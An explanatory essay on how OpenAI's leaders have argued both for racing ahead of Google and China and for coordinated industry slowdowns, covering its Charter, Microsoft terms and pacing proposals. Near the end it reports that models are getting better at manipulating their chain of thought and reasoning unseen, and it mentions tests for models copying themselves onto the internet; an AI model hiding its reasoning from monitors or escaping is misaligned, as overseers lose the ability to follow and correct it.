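# OpenAI's leaders on competition, speed and cooperation with rival labs

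## OpenAI's founding promise, its Charter and its deal with Microsoft

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced AI language models to the wider public in late 2022. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, founded it as a nonprofit research laboratory in December 2015 with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation now controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must also advance a stated mission. OpenAI's closest rivals are Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Meta and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also compete with it. People in the field call the companies training the most capable models of the day frontier labs.

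OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and current methods for it are imperfect. Competition makes alignment harder because each developer has a reason to be less cautious when a rival might get ahead. Researchers call this pressure race dynamics.

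OpenAI's leaders have made two arguments about that pressure. One is that OpenAI should release its models early and stay ahead. The other is that the leading labs should accept common rules and slow down together when needed. Both have roots in the company's first three years.

### The 2015 email

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would receive startup-like pay. The email is in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, part of an archive of industry emails from public records.

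A month later Altman proposed a mission to Musk. They would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", the distributed future that he said "seems the safest" (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). By November he was also planning a safeguard. He told Musk, in an email OpenAI later published in its account of the founding, that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

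Even if nobody could stop AI for good, the May argument doesn't show that the few organisations able to build it could never agree to go slower. Founding another laboratory also had an obvious drawback, since a well-funded competitor gives Google a reason to hurry. Altman bet that a better-intentioned builder would be worth the extra competition. It is hard to tell whether he was right, because nobody can observe how fast Google would have moved alone.

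### The stop-and-assist clause

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a one-page statement of principles. OpenAI wrote that it feared the late stage of AGI development could turn into a race that left too little time for "adequate safety precautions". In what has become known as the stop-and-assist clause, it said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but it gave as a typical trigger that the other project had "a better-than-even chance" of succeeding within two years.

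This is an unusual promise for a company. OpenAI went a little further in March 2019, when it set up a company to raise money from investors. It said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing (OpenAI, 2019). Altman still cited the Charter clause in the February 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and beyond".

In the same Charter, however, OpenAI also argued for staying ahead. Under the heading of technical leadership, it wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. OpenAI was therefore meant to stay at the front of the field until a worthy rival overtook it, and then give up the position it had spent years and billions of dollars building.

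On timing alone, the leaders' own forecasts suggest that moment is close or past. In June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), described in *Built for broad benefit* an internal belief that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems". That date was 21 months away, inside the Charter's two-year window. An automated researcher is narrower than a system that beats people at most paid work, but Altman and Pachocki tied it to a "transition to the post-AGI world". Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, telling reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI, and Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks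 AGI is here*, reported that Brockman was giving a personal view that "we're there".

If OpenAI is that close, rivals of similar strength must be close too, and Altman has conceded that such rivals exist. In May 2025 he described "a world of many great AGI companies". That December he declared a "code red" inside the company, two weeks after Google released a new model. That model had outperformed OpenAI's best, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

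The Charter's commitment to assist another project applies only if that project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. When the lead changes every few months, an executive can always believe that OpenAI is ahead or about to be. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era accompanied an OpenAI model, so anyone who accepts it also accepts that no rival got there first and that OpenAI has no one to assist.

Judging whether a rival is "value-aligned" is harder still. The Charter doesn't define the term or name anyone to apply it, so the decision falls by default to OpenAI, which has the most to lose if the answer is yes. Google seems an awkward candidate, since Altman wanted OpenAI to keep Google from being first. Anthropic seems more likely on paper, because it is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI, and presents safety as its reason for existing. But OpenAI wrote the promise with a single leading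 project in mind. If three or four labs were about equally advanced and OpenAI stopped competing to help one of them, the rest would keep racing, and the least careful lab might take the lead.

A defender could answer that nobody in 2018 was able to write a precise trigger, and that case-by-case agreements were the honest way to admit it. That is a fair defense of the 2018 wording, but by September 2026 the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), which has fought OpenAI's restructuring, was asking the company to confirm that it still held to the promise and to describe any preparations for carrying it out. Judging by the leaders' own statements, the two-year condition appears to have been met. Whether a rival is ahead is open to dispute, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether that rival qualifies. This makes it very hard to show publicly that OpenAI has broken the promise, so the promise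 puts little pressure on the company.

### "Our principles" and whether the Charter still holds

In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under resilience, he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work". He did not mention the Charter or repeat its stop-and-assist clause.

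In some ways the new wording suits the world of 2026 better. It covers several labs and governments at once, and no partner has to be ahead of OpenAI or pass a test of its values. Altman and Pachocki built on it in June by calling for an international body that could slow frontier development when needed. But the new wording states only an expectation, while the Charter makes a commitment. It sets no trigger for collaboration, and OpenAI resumes its own work afterward. OpenAI's chief executive foresaw pauses in a race that the company had been prepared to leave in 2018.

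Altman also wrote on his blog that month about how the race affects people. He said AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things" (quoted in Euronews, 2026), and his answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. The 2015 emails already included the idea of a distributed future, but wide distribution has now replaced stepping aside as the proposed answer to the race.

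OpenAI's commitments to two state governments include its Charter, so Euronews went too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the for-profit company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) has slightly stronger wording, which makes *using* the Charter's principles part of the company's mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring*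 (2025).

So the Charter is in force, but how strongly it binds OpenAI is less clear. Not For Private Gain welcomed the concession but pointed out that the stop-and-assist promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would need to be to bind the company legally. The California memorandum is also weak because it identifies the Charter by web address and does not reproduce the text. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's formal mission, but the notice rule does not list edits to the Charter.

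In June 2026, OpenAI's website still carried the Charter and described it as the principles "we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". OpenAI (2026), its public policy agenda from the same month, instead listed Altman's five principles as the ones guiding its work. Altman had promised in April to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but his essay does not explain how the five principles relate to the Charter's promise.

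### The Microsoft partnership

Investors can make it harder for OpenAI to keep its promises about stepping aside, and its most important investor has been Microsoft. The terms between the two companies have changed repeatedly since 2019, and the pressure on OpenAI to move fast has changed with them.

By March 2019, OpenAI's leaders had decided that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, more than they could raise as a nonprofit, so they created a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Investors also signed papers accepting that the Charter came first, even at the cost of their stake. The cap was meant to remove the temptation to chase unlimited profit, and it might have done so for a company that built AGI. But it did little to discourage the pursuit of profits below the cap,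 since someone who put in $10 million could still take out $1 billion.

Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In OpenAI's announcement of the deal, Brockman (2019) explained that building a product to cover costs would have meant "changing our focus", so OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead. The investment therefore reduced the need to sell products quickly, at least for a while, but it also gave OpenAI a large partner that expected something to commercialise.

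The word "pre-AGI" mattered because Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would end once OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. The nonprofit would then be free to keep AGI off the market if that served humanity better. This was the closest thing in the contract to a brake, but it also gave both companies a reason to hurry. Microsoft had reason to earn what it could before then, and OpenAI could escape its obligations by reaching AGI sooner.

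In January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a further "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment", which press reports put at $10 billion. OpenAI kept the profit cap and the nonprofit's control. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a December 2024 report in The Information about an undisclosed agreement from 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI, and so have a way out of the commercial deal, only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

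Two weeks after the investment, on 7 February 2023, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced a version of the Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. In an interview with The Verge, quoted by Fortune (2023), Nadella called Google "the 800-pound gorilla" of search and hoped it would come out and show it could dance. "And I want people to know that we made them dance," he added. Later that year he attributed the challenge to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). The episode is still a clear example of race dynamics. OpenAI had warned against a competitive race in 2018, and its biggest backer was now taking credit for provoking Google into one. The Charter's concern was the late stage of AGI development, and a search engine launch in 2023 may not count as that, but companies form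 competitive habits early.

Altman gave up the profit cap in May 2025. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published, he argued that the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did with so many strong companies. The economic argument is reasonable, since a company with real competitors is less likely to capture all the value in the world. But dropping the cap also removed a limit on the rewards of winning just as more companies were trying to win. The same reasoning would undercut the stop-and-assist clause, which also depends on one project being ahead, although Altman did not draw that conclusion.

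The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, and Microsoft (2025) published its new terms with OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI Group, worth approximately $135 billion. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would now have to verify the claim, so OpenAI could no longer free itself from its obligations to Microsoft by announcement alone. OpenAI still had a large financial incentive to reach AGI early, because a verified AGI would end the share of revenue that it paid Microsoft, roughly 20% by the estimate in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

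Other terms pushed harder towards speed:

- Microsoft could now pursue AGI on its own or with other partners, so OpenAI's main backer became a potential rival. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology for this before a declaration of AGI, limits on computing power applied, but they sat well above what the leading models of the day required.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. The old brake, by which AGI stayed outside the licence, was gone.
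- OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, a bill that only very fast growth could pay.

The Foundation, which is supposed to restrain the company, also acquired a stake in its growth. It received 26% of OpenAI Group and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could lead the nonprofit to favour speed when the public needed caution. The arrangement's strongest terms for slowing down came from the two states' attorneys general. Directors may consider only the mission, and no shareholder's interests, in decisions on safety and security, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

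OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their deal again on 27 April 2026, a day after Altman published "Our principles". Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI could sell through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, and OpenAI (2026) described them as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported the same.

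The change removed a perverse incentive, because OpenAI no longer saves money by reaching AGI or claiming to have reached it. It also removed the last provision in the contract under which AGI would have altered the business relationship. When reporters asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

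## The argument for releasing early and staying ahead of Google and China

Altman argued for early release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published on 24 February 2023, seventeen days after the Bing launch. He defended moving fast, but ended the essay by asking labs to slow down later.

### The February 2023 argument

Altman argued that AGI's upside is so great that society can't stop it for good and shouldn't want to. People therefore have to learn to live with it, and he doubted that they could do that by thinking ahead. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, he wrote, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". OpenAI's answer is iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, watches what people do with it, fixes what goes wrong and then releases a stronger one. This gives governments time to write rules and workers time to adjust while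 the stakes are still low. A lab that worked in secret and then released a finished AGI would have "one shot to get it right".

He also argued that safety research needs strong models. He said OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable systems, so a lab well behind the frontier would be studying the wrong ones. In a 2026 essay, OpenAI gave a similar reason for having sought far more computing power from around 2017. It recalled that this had seemed "the only way for us to be at the frontier of AI research" and to influence the effects of AGI.

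All of this favours gradual release, but it doesn't settle how soon AGI should arrive. Altman considered that question together with takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Of the four combinations of short or long timelines to AGI and slow or fast takeoff, he wrote that "many of us" thought short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest. A slow takeoff gives researchers longer to study systems that are powerful but not yet overwhelming. The preference for short timelines is more surprising, because most people who worry about AI would like more time.

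Altman gave two reasons for favoring short timelines. He said they seemed "more amenable to coordination" but didn't explain why. Presumably only a few labs could build AGI soon, and a few labs can reach a deal more easily than many. He also said short timelines would mean less of a compute overhang, the unused computing power that builds up while developers hold back and allows a sudden jump when they resume.

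To illustrate an overhang with invented numbers, suppose usable compute grows fourfold a year. Labs that keep training go from 1 unit to 4 after one year and 16 after two, and the public sees a model at each step. If the labs halt for two years while chipmakers carry on, the next model can jump straight from 1 unit to 16, or to 64 after a three-year halt. Nobody gets to study a model at 4 units, when a serious flaw might have shown up while the harm was still tolerable.

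The calculation assumes that companies keep buying chips during a pause. AI compute grows partly because chips improve and partly because companies spend more on them, and a long halt would discourage much of that spending. If better chips alone raised usable compute by 1.4 times a year, it would about double over a two-year halt instead of growing 16-fold. The danger of a pause therefore depends heavily on whether it also covers chip purchases.

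Long timelines with a slow takeoff would give everyone the most time. Altman's ranking therefore works only if that combination is unlikely because waiting makes the takeoff faster. The case for hurrying depends almost entirely on the overhang.

Later in the essay he wrote that it would probably be important for AGI developers to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures", even if only to give society time to adapt. He suggested that the most advanced labs might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used to create new models. OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the harms, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. His plan was to move quickly at first and slow down later together with rivals. But a limit on training alone would leave companies free to stockpile chips, which would create the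 overhang he wanted to avoid.

### Soares, Alexander and the chip purchases

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, commented on a draft of the essay and later made his comments public. He expected sharp changes in what AI could do, whatever companies had released beforehand, so he thought that even after practice on weak systems, researchers would have only one chance to get alignment right. Continuous deployment struck him as "a rationalization for continuing to do the fun/cool work" of pushing capabilities. He also disagreed that safety research needed stronger models yet, because he thought researchers would have had many years of alignment work to catch up on if capabilities had stopped advancing that day.

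Altman changed some wording but, according to Soares, did not engage enough with the arguments to change his mind on the main disagreements. Soares predicts a break that comes later, so four years of fairly smooth progress since ChatGPT don't refute him. In "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and expected people to live through it gradually. If he is right that it has started, his preference for a slow takeoff is now being tested.

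The best-known criticism came from the blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He compared OpenAI's essay to a fine statement on climate change from ExxonMobil, promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, while the company continues to pump oil. He pointed out that gradual release doesn't require speed. A company that wanted society to adapt would release one model, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI, by contrast, had launched ChatGPT in November, helped with Bing in February and was about to launch GPT-4.

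Alexander also complained that even harmless chatbots reduce the time left for alignment research. The forecasting site Metaculus had moved its estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. He thought this was probably an overreaction, but if the new estimate was right, researchers had eight years left instead of twenty.

He then guessed at a better argument for OpenAI than the essay contained. Suppose a careful lab is two years ahead of careless ones. It can give up that lead now to spend two more years studying chatbots, or it can keep advancing and spend the two years later, studying systems that could design weapons. The later research would be more valuable, so the lab should keep advancing for now. He also allowed that an early, frightening accident might bring governments and labs together while there was still time.

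Alexander doubted that a lab's lead would last long enough to let it slow down at the end. DeepMind had thought it was ahead until OpenAI caught up, and within months of OpenAI's language and image models, other companies had comparable ones. The lead has changed hands often since then, which supports his view. No lab has a two-year lead that would let it slow down alone, so the only way to gain time at the end is for several labs to slow down at once.

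OpenAI's own spending plans are even harder to reconcile with this argument. If a chip shortage keeps the takeoff slow, a company that wants a slow takeoff should be wary of ending the shortage. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to expand chipmaking. By December 2025, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, OpenAI was planning to spend "well north of a trillion dollars" on infrastructure over five years.

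As long as nobody slows down, a defender can correctly say that chips in use are not an overhang, because companies use them to serve customers and train the next model, and people see the results as they go. But Altman wanted labs to be able to slow down, and chips that run chatbots today can be switched to training, or to running thousands of copies of an automated researcher, on the day a slowdown ends or collapses. In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If research continued at that pace during a pause in large training runs, the same chips could do a hundred times as much work at that level after two years.

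### The releases from ChatGPT to the "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". Its business customers already had a similar model, so by the logic of iterative deployment this was a small step. Google declared a "code red", as Goldman (2025) recalled, and created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster. It released its chatbot Bard in March 2023. In AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, Sarah Myers West called the competition "a race to the bottom". Former OpenAI director Helen Toner said in an interview covered by Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", so it had no chance to weigh the release's effect on rivals.

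Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI studied how the release might affect the race between AI labs. The *GPT-4 System Card*, its March 2023 report on the model's risks, has a section on "acceleration risk", the danger that racing lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. It also recruited forecasters with strong records in prediction competitions and asked them how different launch plans would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter publicity campaign than GPT-3's.

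OpenAI launched the model on 14 March without the extra six months. Microsoft confirmed the same day that the new Bing, which it had launched with heavy publicity, was already running on it. On publicity, OpenAI said it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet does little when ordinary people can easily try a new ability. That is a fair point, and ChatGPT is a good example, but it is not an argument against the delay. Still, OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a forecast that counted against its own schedule.

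In October 2023 Toner, still on the board, published a paper on costly signals with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Costly signals are promises or actions that leave the sender worse off if it doesn't follow through. The three thought the GPT-4 report was a serious attempt to signal caution, but that ChatGPT had overshadowed it because rivals had rushed or bypassed their own safety reviews to keep up. This looked "strikingly similar" to the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. They wrote more favourably of Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something comparable.

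In an email seen by The New York Times, Altman complained that the paper hurt OpenAI during a federal investigation, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Al-Sibai summarised the exchange in *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. The quoted lines concern damage to the company, not whether ChatGPT had hurried Google. Toner says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. The board dismissed him that November, and he returned within days. Toner has said the reason was a long pattern of dishonesty, so it would be a mistake to read this as a fight over speed.

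OpenAI's testing periods shrank as competition grew. Some testers of o3, released in April 2025, had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to eight people familiar with the process cited in Architecture & Governance's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*. One tester called this "reckless". OpenAI said at the time that automated tests had made the work faster, which may well be part of the explanation.

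Altman declared OpenAI's own "code red" on 1 December 2025, telling staff in a memo, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that OpenAI postponed advertising and shopping features and planned to continue the code red for eight weeks. It also quotes Altman saying of rivals in general, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen."

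OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the alarm had helped but had not set the release date. Her account is plausible because some customers had been testing the model for several weeks. But *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reported that some employees wanted more time to improve it.

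Frequent releases can be good iterative deployment if each step is small. On one coding test, GPT-5.2 scored only about 5 percentage points higher than GPT-5.1. But on OpenAI's own test of professional work, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5, released four months earlier in August. That is very little time for a legislature or a profession to adapt to a change of that size.

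The memo also shows that a race for customers can differ from a race to AGI. Altman wanted OpenAI "at the top of things like LM arena", a leaderboard based on users' votes, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI might have to pause some work on AGI to get there. OpenAI reorganised out of fear of a rival, but Gemini 3 did less damage than Altman had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

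### The case about China

Competition with Google mainly affects OpenAI's business, while the argument about China concerns which governments will control the technology. In the Washington Post in July 2024, Altman described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian states. "There is no third option," he wrote. He called for better security at the labs, more data centres, clearer export rules and new global norms, and he accepted that setting those norms would require continued dialogue with China.

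Six months later China's DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model. Altman responded on X on 27 January 2025 that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In 2023 he had tied the pace of release to what society could absorb. His response to R1 is very direct evidence of race dynamics, because he was publicly saying that a rival had changed OpenAI's schedule.

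OpenAI made the argument to the government in March 2025, in a submission on the US AI Action Plan from Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. It warned that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material, and said the race would effectively be over without that right. OpenAI would have wanted both even if China had no AI industry, which is a reason to check its warning against other evidence.

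Altman repeated the warning to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. He found it hard to say how far ahead America was, but thought the lead was "not a huge amount of time". He said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had suggested to another Senate committee that the government license powerful models. A month after the 2025 hearing, he wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that superintelligence should not be too concentrated in any person, company or country, which is hard to reconcile with an American victory.

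In 2026 OpenAI's leaders argued both for staying ahead and against racing at all costs. In February the company told a House committee that DeepSeek was training its models on the outputs of American ones. If so, releasing early gives away part of the lead that OpenAI says it must protect. In June Altman and Pachocki called for an international body, and in September Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" if one takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the passage.

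Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist on Chinese technology, warned in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office that Americans "lack the means to know" how long their lead in AI will last. By 2022, Chang noted, researchers had identified ten major Chinese efforts to reach AGI through language models. Better measurements now exist, at least for hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimated on 6 November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the fourfold annual growth in the earlier example, Horinger would need nearly two years to catch up even if Colossus 2 did not grow.

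Comparing two sites doesn't show the gap between two countries, and the gap in models is much smaller. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by months, partly because their developers can learn from what American companies release. A pause of a few months would therefore reduce the United States' advantage in chips only a little, but it could use up most of its lead in models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the US cannot pause. His position is fairly strong against stopping alone for a year, but much weaker against a short pause, or one that China also observes and that inspectors can verify.

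Racing also affects what China does. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI predicted that the model's main international effect would be to increase demand for competing products in other countries. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, found that ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders anxious about falling behind and about their hold on ideology at home. They responded by regulating generative AI to protect domestic stability. A government that fears the technology for its own reasons might have some interest in limits, though censoring chatbots is very different from restricting how powerful they become.

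The US and Chinese governments started talking about AI in autumn 2026. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China, in its account of the meeting, called for AI to stay "always under human control", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Neither government has announced any limit on how fast its companies may build AI.

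## The argument for common rules and a joint slowdown

Since 2023 OpenAI's leaders have also asked for limits that would bind both their own company and its rivals. Their reason is that a lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Suppose four labs are equally advanced and one spends three extra months on safety work. It loses customers and researchers to the others, and the public is hardly safer, because the other three carry on. If all four take the three months, none of them falls behind. But any of them could then get ahead by secretly continuing, so a deal needs someone to set the limit, someone to check that labs follow it and a known point at which it applies.

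### The 2023 proposals

Shortly after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The institute quoted Altman's suggestion from a month earlier that the leading labs might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models. It agreed with him and said that point had come.

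Altman answered the letter at an MIT event in April. He agreed with parts of it but said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

Altman offered an alternative when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a new federal agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman repeated that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He also wondered what the labs should do when a six-month pause ended, and whether they would just pause for another six.

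That is a good objection to a pause with a fixed end date, which expires whether or not anyone has learned anything. A safety standard holds a model back until the model meets it. But the licence was the part that would have made the plan enforceable, and Altman had turned against mandatory approval by the time he testified again in May 2025.

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, the most complete design for coordination that OpenAI's leaders have produced. They proposed that major governments could set up a joint project that many existing labs would join, or that the labs could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. An international authority would back the agreement. Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.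 The new authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, and it could find large projects by tracking chips and energy use.

The three wanted weaker models exempt from the common rules, warning against diluting the focus on superintelligence "by applying similar standards to technology far below this bar" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*). They also wanted people around the world to democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism."

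The plan had two weak points. The limit of "a certain rate per year" had no unit, because there was no agreed scale for capability. The atomic agency also can't punish violators, only report them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, home to most of the leading labs, both hold vetoes. An AI agency built the same way could expose cheating by either country but not stop it.

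### From shared standards to pacing

OpenAI's next proposal, in *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), asked for less. It called for frontier labs to agree on safety principles and to share research, warnings about new risks and "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". The labs would write these rules themselves, and OpenAI named nobody to check them. It compared the process to the history of building codes, though those codes work largely because an inspector can refuse to let anyone move into a building.

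OpenAI raised the question of "whether the whole field should slow development" as it approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. It left the answer to "global decisions" that it did not specify. It no longer proposed a licensing agency. OpenAI thought that AI roughly as capable as the systems of the time needed little new regulation, and that ordinary regulation could do little if superintelligence came very fast. In that case, it expected to work closely with the executive branch and with safety agencies in several countries.

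In their June 2026 plan, Altman and Pachocki revived the proposal for an international body because "the incentives around commercial and national competition are hard to escape". The body would let the world slow frontier development "when needed", but they did not say who would decide when that was. In the same plan, they put building an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's goals because they believed alignment work would need AI's help. An effective body might therefore have to slow OpenAI's top priority.

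The word "pacing" spread the following month. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but left open when to use those tools to slow down. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in 2024, was among the supporters who added comments. Another argued for building the tools "before we need them".

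On 6 September, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist suggested that a slowdown would soon be needed. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He worried largely about monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so training gives the model no direct reason to hide a bad plan from researchers who read it.

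Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, has improved so much that models can work out more without writing anything down.

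He wanted company policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to become "widely mandated safety bars", which third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. The framework sets out the dangerous capabilities OpenAI tests for and the safeguards they require. Until such bars existed, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

Pachocki also wrote that the best argument for training smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other people's AI. A Chinese commentator responded to this in Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026, roughly "We must not be scared by Silicon Valley's talk of braking on AI"), writing that if someone argues both that he must be fastest and that everyone should slow down, only the first half will ever happen. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a government can keep its missiles while it negotiates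 to cut everyone's. But this justification gets weaker the longer the talks go on without a result.

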